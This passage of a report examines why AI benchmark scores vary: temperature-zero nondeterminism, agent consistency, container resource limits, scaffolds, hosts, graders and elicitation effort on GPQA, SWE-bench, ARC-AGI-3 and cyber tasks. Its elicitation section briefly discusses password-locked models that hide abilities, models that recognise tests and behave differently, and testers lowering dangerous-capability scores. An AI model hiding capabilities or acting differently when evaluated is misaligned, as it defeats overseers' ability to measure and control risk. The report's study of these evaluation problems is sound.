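The company asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new calculations took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. A tester who reaches the model over the internet cannot make this change, because only whoever runs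 the server can.

Small differences matter more for agents, models that work through a scaffold over many steps. Bjarnason and colleagues examined a temperature-zero run in which a model's reasoning about a software bug began with the same 93 tokens as in another run. The model then searched one file in the first run and a whole directory in the other, and only the directory search led to a correct fix. Temperature zero did not reduce the variation in scores for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold.

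Lowering the temperature can also change the ability being tested. With a simple scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. For example, a model might answer one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. This removes the variation between runs but increases the variation in scores between questions, which repeating the test cannot reduce.

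### Agents across repeated runs

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measured how consistently agents perform. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on every task of two benchmarks, at temperature zero where the developer allowed it. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The team used only the 26 τ-bench tasks that earlier researchers had verified, because the other 24 of the original 50 contained errors.

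Their measure of outcome consistency starts from p, the share of the five runs in which the agent completes a given task. The task's consistency is (2p − 1)², and the score is the average over all tasks. Five successes or five failures give 1, a split of four to one gives 0.36, and a split of three to two gives 0.04. (With only five runs the measure is somewhat generous, since an agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would average 0.2.)

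Outcome consistency was low across all the models. On τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% of the tasks with a consistency of 0.795, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. An agent would get that consistency if its runs split four to one on about a third of the tasks and agreed on the rest. Consistency was lower on GAIA, where the six agents at the top of Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* scored 0.64 to 0.72, although their accuracy ranged from 20% to 75%.

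These values also indicate how much an overall score will vary between runs. The average variance per task is (1 − consistency) / 4, so the standard deviation of a single-run score is roughly √((1 − consistency) / (4n)), where n is the number of tasks. That is more than 4 points for GPT-5.2 on the 26 airline tasks, and about 2 points for an agent with a consistency of 0.70 on GAIA's 165 tasks. An agent can therefore be quite unpredictable on individual tasks and still have a fairly repeatable average if the test has enough tasks.

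In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the Princeton team points out that two agents with the same average accuracy can fail in different ways. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its operator can identify those tasks and assign them to a person. The operator can't do this if the agent fails on different tasks each time. The team therefore asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement rather than an option that testers weigh against cost.

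Newer models still have this problem. Across models released in the 24 months to mid-2026, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which covers consistency as well as how well agents cope with disturbances and predict their own failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark and caution that other scaffolds could give quite different results. They also think that running the agents at temperature zero may have made them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximize accuracy.

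### The machines that run the test

The tester's computer hardly matters when a model answers multiple-choice questions, but an agent that installs software and runs programs depends on it. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the testing system, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

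Each task ran in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allowance, while the provider behind the official leaderboard tolerated brief excesses. To measure the effect of this difference, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap in scores between the strictest and most generous settings, too large to be plausibly due to chance.

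Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement of the recommended allowance to 2.1% at three times the allowance and 0.5% without a limit. Scores hardly changed up to three times the allowance, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory, which made the test easier.

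Generous resource limits help some models more than others. On one statistical task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages, which exhausts the memory under a strict limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the necessary mathematics themselves and need little memory. The resource limit can therefore affect which model scores higher, as well as the scores themselves.

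The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. The company found the same pattern on Terminal-Bench with several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other developers' models. It has also seen pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it has not measured this.

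Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their setups. Scores differed by just under 2 points across moderate resource settings, and ordinary statistical error adds to that. The company recommends that benchmarks state both a guaranteed resource allowance and a higher limit at which the system stops the task. It recommends setting the two close enough together that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench, a limit of three times the allowance met that condition and cut infrastructure errors by almost two thirds.

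### What more runs can't fix

Regulators can still compare evaluation scores despite this variation, because testers can estimate most of it from the runs themselves and reduce its effect by averaging more runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of nine runs has a standard error of half a point. A single run of each model is enough to detect a difference of 10 points on SWE-bench Verified. Smaller differences require many more runs, because halving the error takes four times as many. The 36 runs needed to detect a 1-point difference amount to 18,000 attempts per model, which a large developer can afford more easily than a university or a small institute.

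Repeating a test does not reduce the error that comes from the selection of questions. For DeepSWE-preview, if the score is meant to measure performance on software bugs in general, a standard error of about 1.5 points would remain after any number of runs on the same 500 tasks. Only more tasks would lower it, and good tasks are slow and expensive to write. Similarly, a bank that lends to 200 safe companies, none of which has ever defaulted, learns nothing about their true default rate by running its model again.

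Repeating a test also doesn't correct errors that push every run in the same direction. Running it at different hours averages out the effect of busy servers, but a memory limit that is too strict lowers the score every time. A team with such a limit could run its test 36 times and get closely matching scores that are all several points too low. The error becomes visible only when someone changes the setup or compares the results with those of a team that uses a different one.

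## Reproducibility: how prompts, scaffolds and model access change a score

Premise 2 of the argument is that a second team testing the same model with its own setup gets the same score. That team has to choose a prompt, a method of accessing the model, a grader and, for agents, a scaffold, often without knowing what the first team chose. These choices now make little difference to most leading models' scores on multiple-choice tests, but on agent tests they can change a score by tens of points and reverse the ranking of two models.

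### Prompts

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting changes that kept a question's meaning the same could shift a language model's score by a very large amount. Many models of that period also had trouble giving their answers in the required form. Three older models scored between 13% and 15% when Epoch AI tested them on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Epoch AI's grader gave credit only for answers written as "Answer:" followed by a letter, and the models often did not use that format. Another team with a more lenient grader would have got higher scores from the same answers.

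Testers still use different prompts for this benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four code libraries for running evaluations. One ends each question with "Let's think step by step", two specify the exact form of the last line, and the fourth only instructs the model to answer with a letter. Their default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. One library also gives some models a long set of standing instructions and others none.

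Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that range is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it kept the implementation the same. There could still be an effect of two or three points, but the results for this model show no sign of the swings that testers saw in 2023.

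Scores that developers publish themselves are a harder test of premise 2, because the developer and the outside tester make all their choices separately. Epoch AI compared the two for eight models on GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
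| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Every difference is under 3 points, and none is statistically significant. (The reported figure for Mistral Large comes from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed.) Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

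But its significance test is lenient. The standard errors of 2 to 3 points include error from the selection of questions, which largely cancels out in the comparison because both sides used the same 198 questions. For seven of the eight models, the test would not have detected a gap of 4 points. Six of the seven developer-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven is 1.1 points. This pattern may be due to chance. If it is a real bias, it matters only when two models' scores are very close or a score is near a threshold.

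The comparison covers only the best model that Epoch AI had tested from each developer, so it leaves out a known mismatch. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI's average over 16 runs was 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

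For the newest models, close agreement between setups on GPQA Diamond is weaker evidence of reproducibility because their scores are near the maximum. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3% and has Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, a gap of about two questions. A model that scores 96% in one setup can score at most four points higher in another.

### Scaffolds

Switching an agent's scaffold can change its prompt, temperature, tools and memory at once. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives both figures as percentage points. Chance can't explain gaps of that size, since repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues differed by at most 6 points.

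Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up such a test, especially for weaker models. A plausible reason is that a strong model can make up for a poor scaffold, for example by writing its own search command when the scaffold doesn't provide one.

Testers who want to compare models can run all of them in one simple scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent. Testers who want to know the most that current AI can do need to test the leading commercial products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which developers tune to their own models. Scores from the two approaches don't belong in the same ranking. A tester who customizes the scaffold for each model also risks tuning it to the benchmark.

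Standard scaffolds also change over time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a score from before the upgrade is comparable with a later one only if Epoch AI has retested the older model. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark the same month. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination (test material appearing in models' training data) and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead.

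The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the non-profit used OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, to reproduce the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on that newer benchmark. It did this to check its testing system. An outsider can therefore reproduce an agent's score, at least when the developer names its scaffold and makes it available.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

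ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games on a grid. The player gets no rules and no stated goal and has to discover both by trying things out. The score compares the number of actions the model needs on each level with the number that people needed. A score of 100% means that the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The non-profit ARC Prize runs the official tests on games that it keeps private.

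In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the scaffold. After each action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, which is the working-out it writes before acting. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part.

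OpenAI kept Sol's private reasoning and summarized old material, a method called compaction, instead of deleting it. With these two settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize has since tested some newer models in two ways. Its standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its provider adapter also uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores were 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter. At low reasoning effort, they were 17.5% and 98.0%. Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the adapter, where all six settings gave scores between 96.7% and 99.9%. The best adapter run was also cheaper,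 at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run with the standard scaffold.

The scaffold also affects which developer is ahead. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports standard and adapter scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only the standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2, which is very probably an adapter score because the figures listed there for the other two models match their adapter scores.

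| Model | Standard scaffold (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

With the standard scaffold, Fable leads Astra by 11 points and Argon by 31. With adapters, Astra is first and all three are within 2.5 points of each other, which is too close for a firm ranking because ARC Prize relies on a single run. A reader who compares Astra's adapter score with Fable's standard score sees Astra ahead by 19 points, but Astra leads by at most 2.5 points when both models use the same setup. The order of the models on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the setup, whereas the banks in the Basel Committee's lending exercise largely agreed on the order of the borrowers.

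ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which scaffold makes a test fair. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replies that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It also wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted scaffold scored 97.1% on a game that the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

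OpenAI answers that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them that way, so a test without it measures conditions that few users meet. The Duke result doesn't count against this, because keeping earlier reasoning and summarizing a long history help with almost any task and give no hints about a particular game. Identical conditions are also not equally hard for every model. Switching from the adapter to the standard scaffold lowers Fable's score by about 17 points, Astra's by 30 and Argon's by 48. The standard score is a reasonable measure of how well a model manages with only its own notes. An authority that wants to know what people can do with the product should look at the adapter score. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels them.

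Specialized scaffolds can raise the score much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. With this scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% with the official scaffold and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize has not verified the result. The researchers also reran, with more reasoning effort, every game on which Sol scored below 80 and kept the better score, which can only raise the total.

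The standard scaffold has also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new standard prompt that explicitly invites the model to pass notes to its next turn. ARC Prize decided not to retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. Their scores therefore come from a slightly different test than those of later models.

### Reaching the model

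Even with the same prompt and scaffold, a model's score can depend on which company hosts it. Developers usually run their closed models themselves or through a few partners, but anyone can download an open model, so many companies host the same one and sell access to it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different companies, four times each, and kept everything else the same. Every model's scores differed between hosts, though by more for some models than for others.

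Many of the differences came from plain faults:

- Some hosts turned away requests because too many arrived at once.
- Others returned empty answers, or cut answers off although the model had not reached its token limit.
- Several enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA Diamond questions, and a few hosts did not allow that many.
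- One host never received the setting for reasoning effort from the service that passed on the requests, so the low, medium and high settings all gave the same performance.

In the experiment, Epoch AI tried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the host loses 5% of the answers at random, the score falls to 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, and a reader who sees only that figure will think the model is less capable. Epoch AI normally removes such errors before publishing scores, so careful testers' results should differ less than those in the experiment. Removing the errors takes time and money, which small teams may not have.

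The problem is worst for new models, because hosts tend to find and fix faults in the weeks after a release, when demand for independent scores is greatest. For example, hosts served GLM-4.6, which was recent at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3.

Even with one host, a tester may be able to choose between APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a model. Most companies offer a version of Chat Completions, an older OpenAI interface, which lets testers use the same code for many models but doesn't always support everything a model can do. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and Chat Completions on τ-bench, the customer service test. The cause may be similar to that on ARC-AGI-3, since an agent that loses its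 earlier reasoning between steps has to start over. Epoch AI advises testers to use the interface that suits each model, but its published settings list Chat Completions for its own tests of OpenAI's models.

The developer's own service is the natural reference for an open model, but a tester that must keep its questions secret may be unable to use it. Epoch AI notes that these services often offer weaker guarantees of data security than other hosts. ARC Prize tests models only through companies that agree not to retain its data. A government institute with sensitive questions about weapons faces the same constraint, and its score may differ from the developer's because it used a different host.

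### Missing tasks

Two teams can report scores on the same benchmark without having run the same tasks. When OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, it left out 23 of the 500 problems because it could not get those problems to run on its systems. Epoch AI uses the 484 problems it has confirmed work on its own computers.

Suppose a model solves 334 of 477 problems, or 70%, but the full set has 500. If it would have failed all 23 missing problems, its score on the full set is 66.8%. If it would have solved them all, the score is 71.4%. Repeating the runs on the other 477 can't reduce this 4.6-point uncertainty. The extremes are unlikely, but the missing problems may not be typical, because problems that are hard to run may also be unusually hard or easy to solve.

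Testers also treat missing results differently. ARC Prize counts a task as wrong if the model could not produce a full set of outputs, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Under that rule, the model in the example gets 66.8%, while a team that drops the missing problems reports 70% for the same answers, and both figures are correct.

When agents can search the web, the test may change from one team's run to the next. An agent may find the benchmark's answers on a website, so testers have to continually update their lists of blocked sites. A team with an incomplete list can get a higher score for the same model, even if the rest of its setup is correct.

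### Graders

The grader matters least when each question has one correct letter, as on GPQA Diamond, because the letter is clear enough in most modern models' answers. Coding benchmarks run the model's program against automated tests, so two teams that use the same tests should grade the same program the same way.

Human reviewers can still disagree with the automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR paid four people who maintain software projects used in the benchmark to review proposed fixes for 95 of its 500 problems, across three projects. The fixes came from five AI models and from the original human programmers. The maintainers would have rejected many of the AI fixes that pass the automated tests. A team that used human reviewers would therefore report a lower score for the same work.

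Some benchmarks rely on a second language model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the second model extracts the answer and decides whether it is correct. On τ-bench, it plays the customer, so it affects what the agent has to handle. Epoch AI warns that the choice of second model can change the score substantially. Suppose 700 of a model's 1,000 answers are clearly right, 250 are clearly wrong and 50 are partly right. A strict grader would give the model 70% and a lenient one 75%. If two developers use different graders, a 5-point gap between their models may come entirely from how the graders treat partly right answers.

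### Re-running published results

Most of the evidence so far comes from single benchmarks. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project led by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere, has collected results on a much larger scale. It introduces a common format for recording evaluation results and a public database that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, many of them variations on popular ones. If two teams report conflicting scores, the database keeps both, along with whatever is known about how each team got its result.

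For IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, researchers reran models on tasks from the leaderboards of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, and compared the results with the official records. They report that most results matched well and that defects in the procedure explained the differences in the rest.

Much larger gaps, of up to 20 percentage points according to IBM Research, appear when teams use different software for what is supposed to be the same evaluation. Researchers at Hugging Face found conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and traced them to different evaluation libraries. One library might count whichever of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, while another might count only a letter the model writes.

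The missing documentation makes such gaps hard to explain. In the project's data, model providers named the platform that served the model only 2% of the time and disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time, so a second team often can't copy the first team's setup. Rerunning every evaluation is also impractical. The project estimates that reproducing the combined results in its database would cost up to $370,000, excluding agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which need far more computation.

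The successful HELM and SWE-Bench Pro checks also don't establish premise 2, because in both cases the second team tried to follow the original procedure, and premise 2 is about teams that make their own choices. The premise holds fairly well for tests with short, fixed answers, if the model can follow the required format and the service hosting it works properly. On GPQA Diamond, independent scores for leading models usually agree to within about 3 points. For agents, premise 2 is false. A second team can expect a similar score only if it uses the same scaffold, interface, tasks and grader, as well as the same second model if the test relies on one.

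Outsiders can't check a score if the tasks are secret, even with complete documentation. ARC Prize publishes its code and invites others to reproduce its results, but most of them can do so only on the public games. It regards those games as harder than the ones in its official test and treats scores on the two sets as consistent if they are within 15 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official test. An outsider who reproduced the public score exactly would therefore learn little about whether the official score was right.

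## Elicitation effort: how hard the tester tries to bring out a capability

Two teams can get similar scores for a model because neither tried very hard to bring out its capabilities. If both use the same scaffold with the same low token limit, the limit lowers both scores by about the same amount. Premise 3, that testers try equally hard to bring out what each model can do, fails in current practice. It is harder to fix than premise 2 because a team that copies another team's setup also copies its lack of effort.

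### What counts as elicitation

The Network defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a trained model's abilities in order to measure them at a level relevant to the purpose of the evaluation. The effort required depends on that purpose, so a tester measuring what a skilled attacker could get out of a model has to work harder than one measuring how well the model serves ordinary customers.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists common elicitation techniques. Testers prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it tools such as a command line, or build a scaffold around it. They may also generate several answers and choose the best, or have several copies of the model criticize each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation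 would.

Elicitation is deliberate, unlike faults that also lower scores, such as a host cutting off answers halfway. A tester repairs a fault but deals with weak elicitation by doing more work, and it isn't always obvious which of the two caused a failure. METR (2024) proposed sorting failures by how easily a tester could fix them. "Spurious" failures have a simple fix that works on nearly all tasks. Examples are a prompt that accidentally cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs, where a fix for one task may do harm on another, fall in between. For example, an agent that checks every step will make fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens.

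METR wants testers to correct spurious failures even in the final test, by rerunning the task or counting the run as a success. Real failures that remain after tuning still count as failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and refuses in 10. A tester following METR's rule could report a score of 60%, while one who counts refusals as failures would report 50%. METR described these guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

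### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, unless it guessed, cheated or had seen the solution in training. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right way to bring it out. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, apart from chance and false successes like these. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues similarly that when an academic paper makes a claim about a model's capabilities without describing the elicitation, the claim is really about a testing configuration.

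Lower bounds are hard to compare. If Anna has lifted 50 kg and Ben has lifted 60 kg, we can conclude that Ben is stronger only if 50 kg is the most Anna can lift. She may have stopped there because no heavier weights were available.

When a test finds no sign of an ability, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, but a tester's method brings it out in only 1% of attempts. The tester has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing nothing in 100 independent attempts, so a clean result is weak evidence that the ability is absent. With a method that works in 5% of attempts, the chance falls to 0.6%.

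The tester needs a way to estimate that percentage. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls for a positive control, a reference model that is known to have the ability. If the method rarely brings out the ability in the reference model, its failure to do so in a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. METR had suggested a similar check with a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A control is informative only if the new model responds to the method as the reference model does, and a model that recognises the test may not. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that tests of behaviour give no upper bound on capability unless the model cooperates.

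### The same conditions or the best effort

Like an identical prompt, an identical inference budget may happen to suit one model better than another. The following scores for two invented models show how the choice of budget alone can decide the ranking:

| Tokens per task | Invented model A (%) | Invented model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 42 | 25 |
| 1 million | 50 | 41 |
| 10 million | 53 | 57 |
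| 100 million | 54 | 70 |

Model A uses a small token budget well and then stops improving, while Model B needs more tokens but keeps improving. A tester who gives both models 1 million tokens finds A ahead by 9 points, and one who gives both 100 million finds B ahead by 16. If a law set a threshold at 60%, only the second tester would find that B exceeds it.

Trying to get the best score out of each model avoids accidentally favouring one of them, but a difference in effort can then explain a difference in scores. If model A's developer picks a budget of 10 million tokens and model B's developer picks 1 million, A appears to lead by 12 points, although B is ahead when both get 10 million. Readers could correct for the token budgets if both developers published them, but they could hardly correct for one team spending three months improving its scaffold and the other an afternoon.

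Testers may also have a reason not to try hard. A developer that advertises a model's coding skill wants a high score, but a developer that would have to add safeguards above some level of dangerous capability benefits from a low one. To address this, METR's guidelines allow testers to exclude or repeat faulty runs, but METR treats it as evidence of gaming if doing so significantly lowers the total score.

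### Tuning on some questions and scoring on others

AISI wrote its elicitation protocol because existing methods were often inconsistent and did not transfer well between models and tasks. Its researchers first establish a baseline, so that they can tell whether a technique helps, and run a small pilot study. They then fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques that might raise its score. They report both the techniques that worked and those that didn't, which saves colleagues from repeating the unsuccessful ones.

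The Network has adopted AISI's division of the questions into three separate sets. For the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the procedure might look like this:

1. The tester sets aside about 4 questions for exploration (the guidance suggests 2 to 5) and reads the model's answers by hand, to see whether it understands the task or refuses.
2. The tester uses about 150 questions, within the suggested 70–80%, to try out prompts and settings. A log records each change, the reason for it and its effect, including the settings that the tester discarded.
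3. When tuning is over, the tester runs the final setup on the remaining 44 questions, which nobody has looked at during tuning, and reports that score.

The report should also state the reasoning effort and whether the developer's safeguards were on or off, with a reason for that choice. If the tester tried to get around them, the Network wants the methods and their effects documented.

The Network calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It can inflate a score even if the tuning doesn't help. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts that all work equally well, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 scores will on average be 3.7 points too high, and the tester will report it as the result of a better prompt. The gain disappears on new questions. The comparison with a rival model is also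 biased if the tester ran that model with only one prompt, because its score isn't inflated in this way. METR regards a much higher score on the tuning questions than on the final ones as a possible sign of this problem, especially if the model also fails in different ways on the two sets.

Dividing a small benchmark makes its scores less precise. At an accuracy of 77%, the standard error is about 3 points with all 198 questions but more than 6 with 44. Two institutes that each pick their 44 questions at random will also have only about ten in common, so they lose most of the advantage of comparing answers question by question. They could avoid this by agreeing on one division, provided that they also keep the final questions hidden. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and with a very large benchmark the tuning set can be a much smaller share.

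### Larger budgets on cyber tasks

The best-measured form of elicitation effort is the inference budget, and the gain in performance from raising it is called inference scaling. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported tests of whether the usual budget limits lead testers to underestimate what models can do in cyberattacks. Each ran part of its private set of cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method so that models could keep working through these longer attempts.

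According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about four and a half times over that range, so each doubling adds a little over 5 points. At that rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

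A single attempt with the full budget is still cheap. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, and some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost close to $100. However, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 at AISI's average. AISI cautions that the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

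Later AISI work, *More compute, more capability*, shows how much the token budget can affect conclusions about the most advanced models. It uses the time horizon, here the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon at the frontier was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also raised the estimated pace of progress, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the previous year.

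A fixed token limit affects long tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. AISI found this pattern, with a lot of variation, in 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every model at 10 million would have seen none of them finish, and might have concluded that they were equally harmless.

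Token budgets matter less once a test is too easy for a model. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest of its narrower cyber tasks, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks take a person at most 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon is also an extrapolation.

### Gains outside cybersecurity

The effect of a larger budget varies greatly between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three generations of models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, the newest from March 2026, in one simple scaffold. They let each model submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. Each model made ten attempts at every task, half of them with feedback on whether its answers were right. The table shows the average gain over the budgets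 that published evaluations typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
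| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI's summary of the research reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. More tokens probably help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and medical advice is difficult for a model to check.

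Testers can also give a model very different amounts of help with the same number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 9 points without feedback and by 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but less realistic for someone with an open research question.

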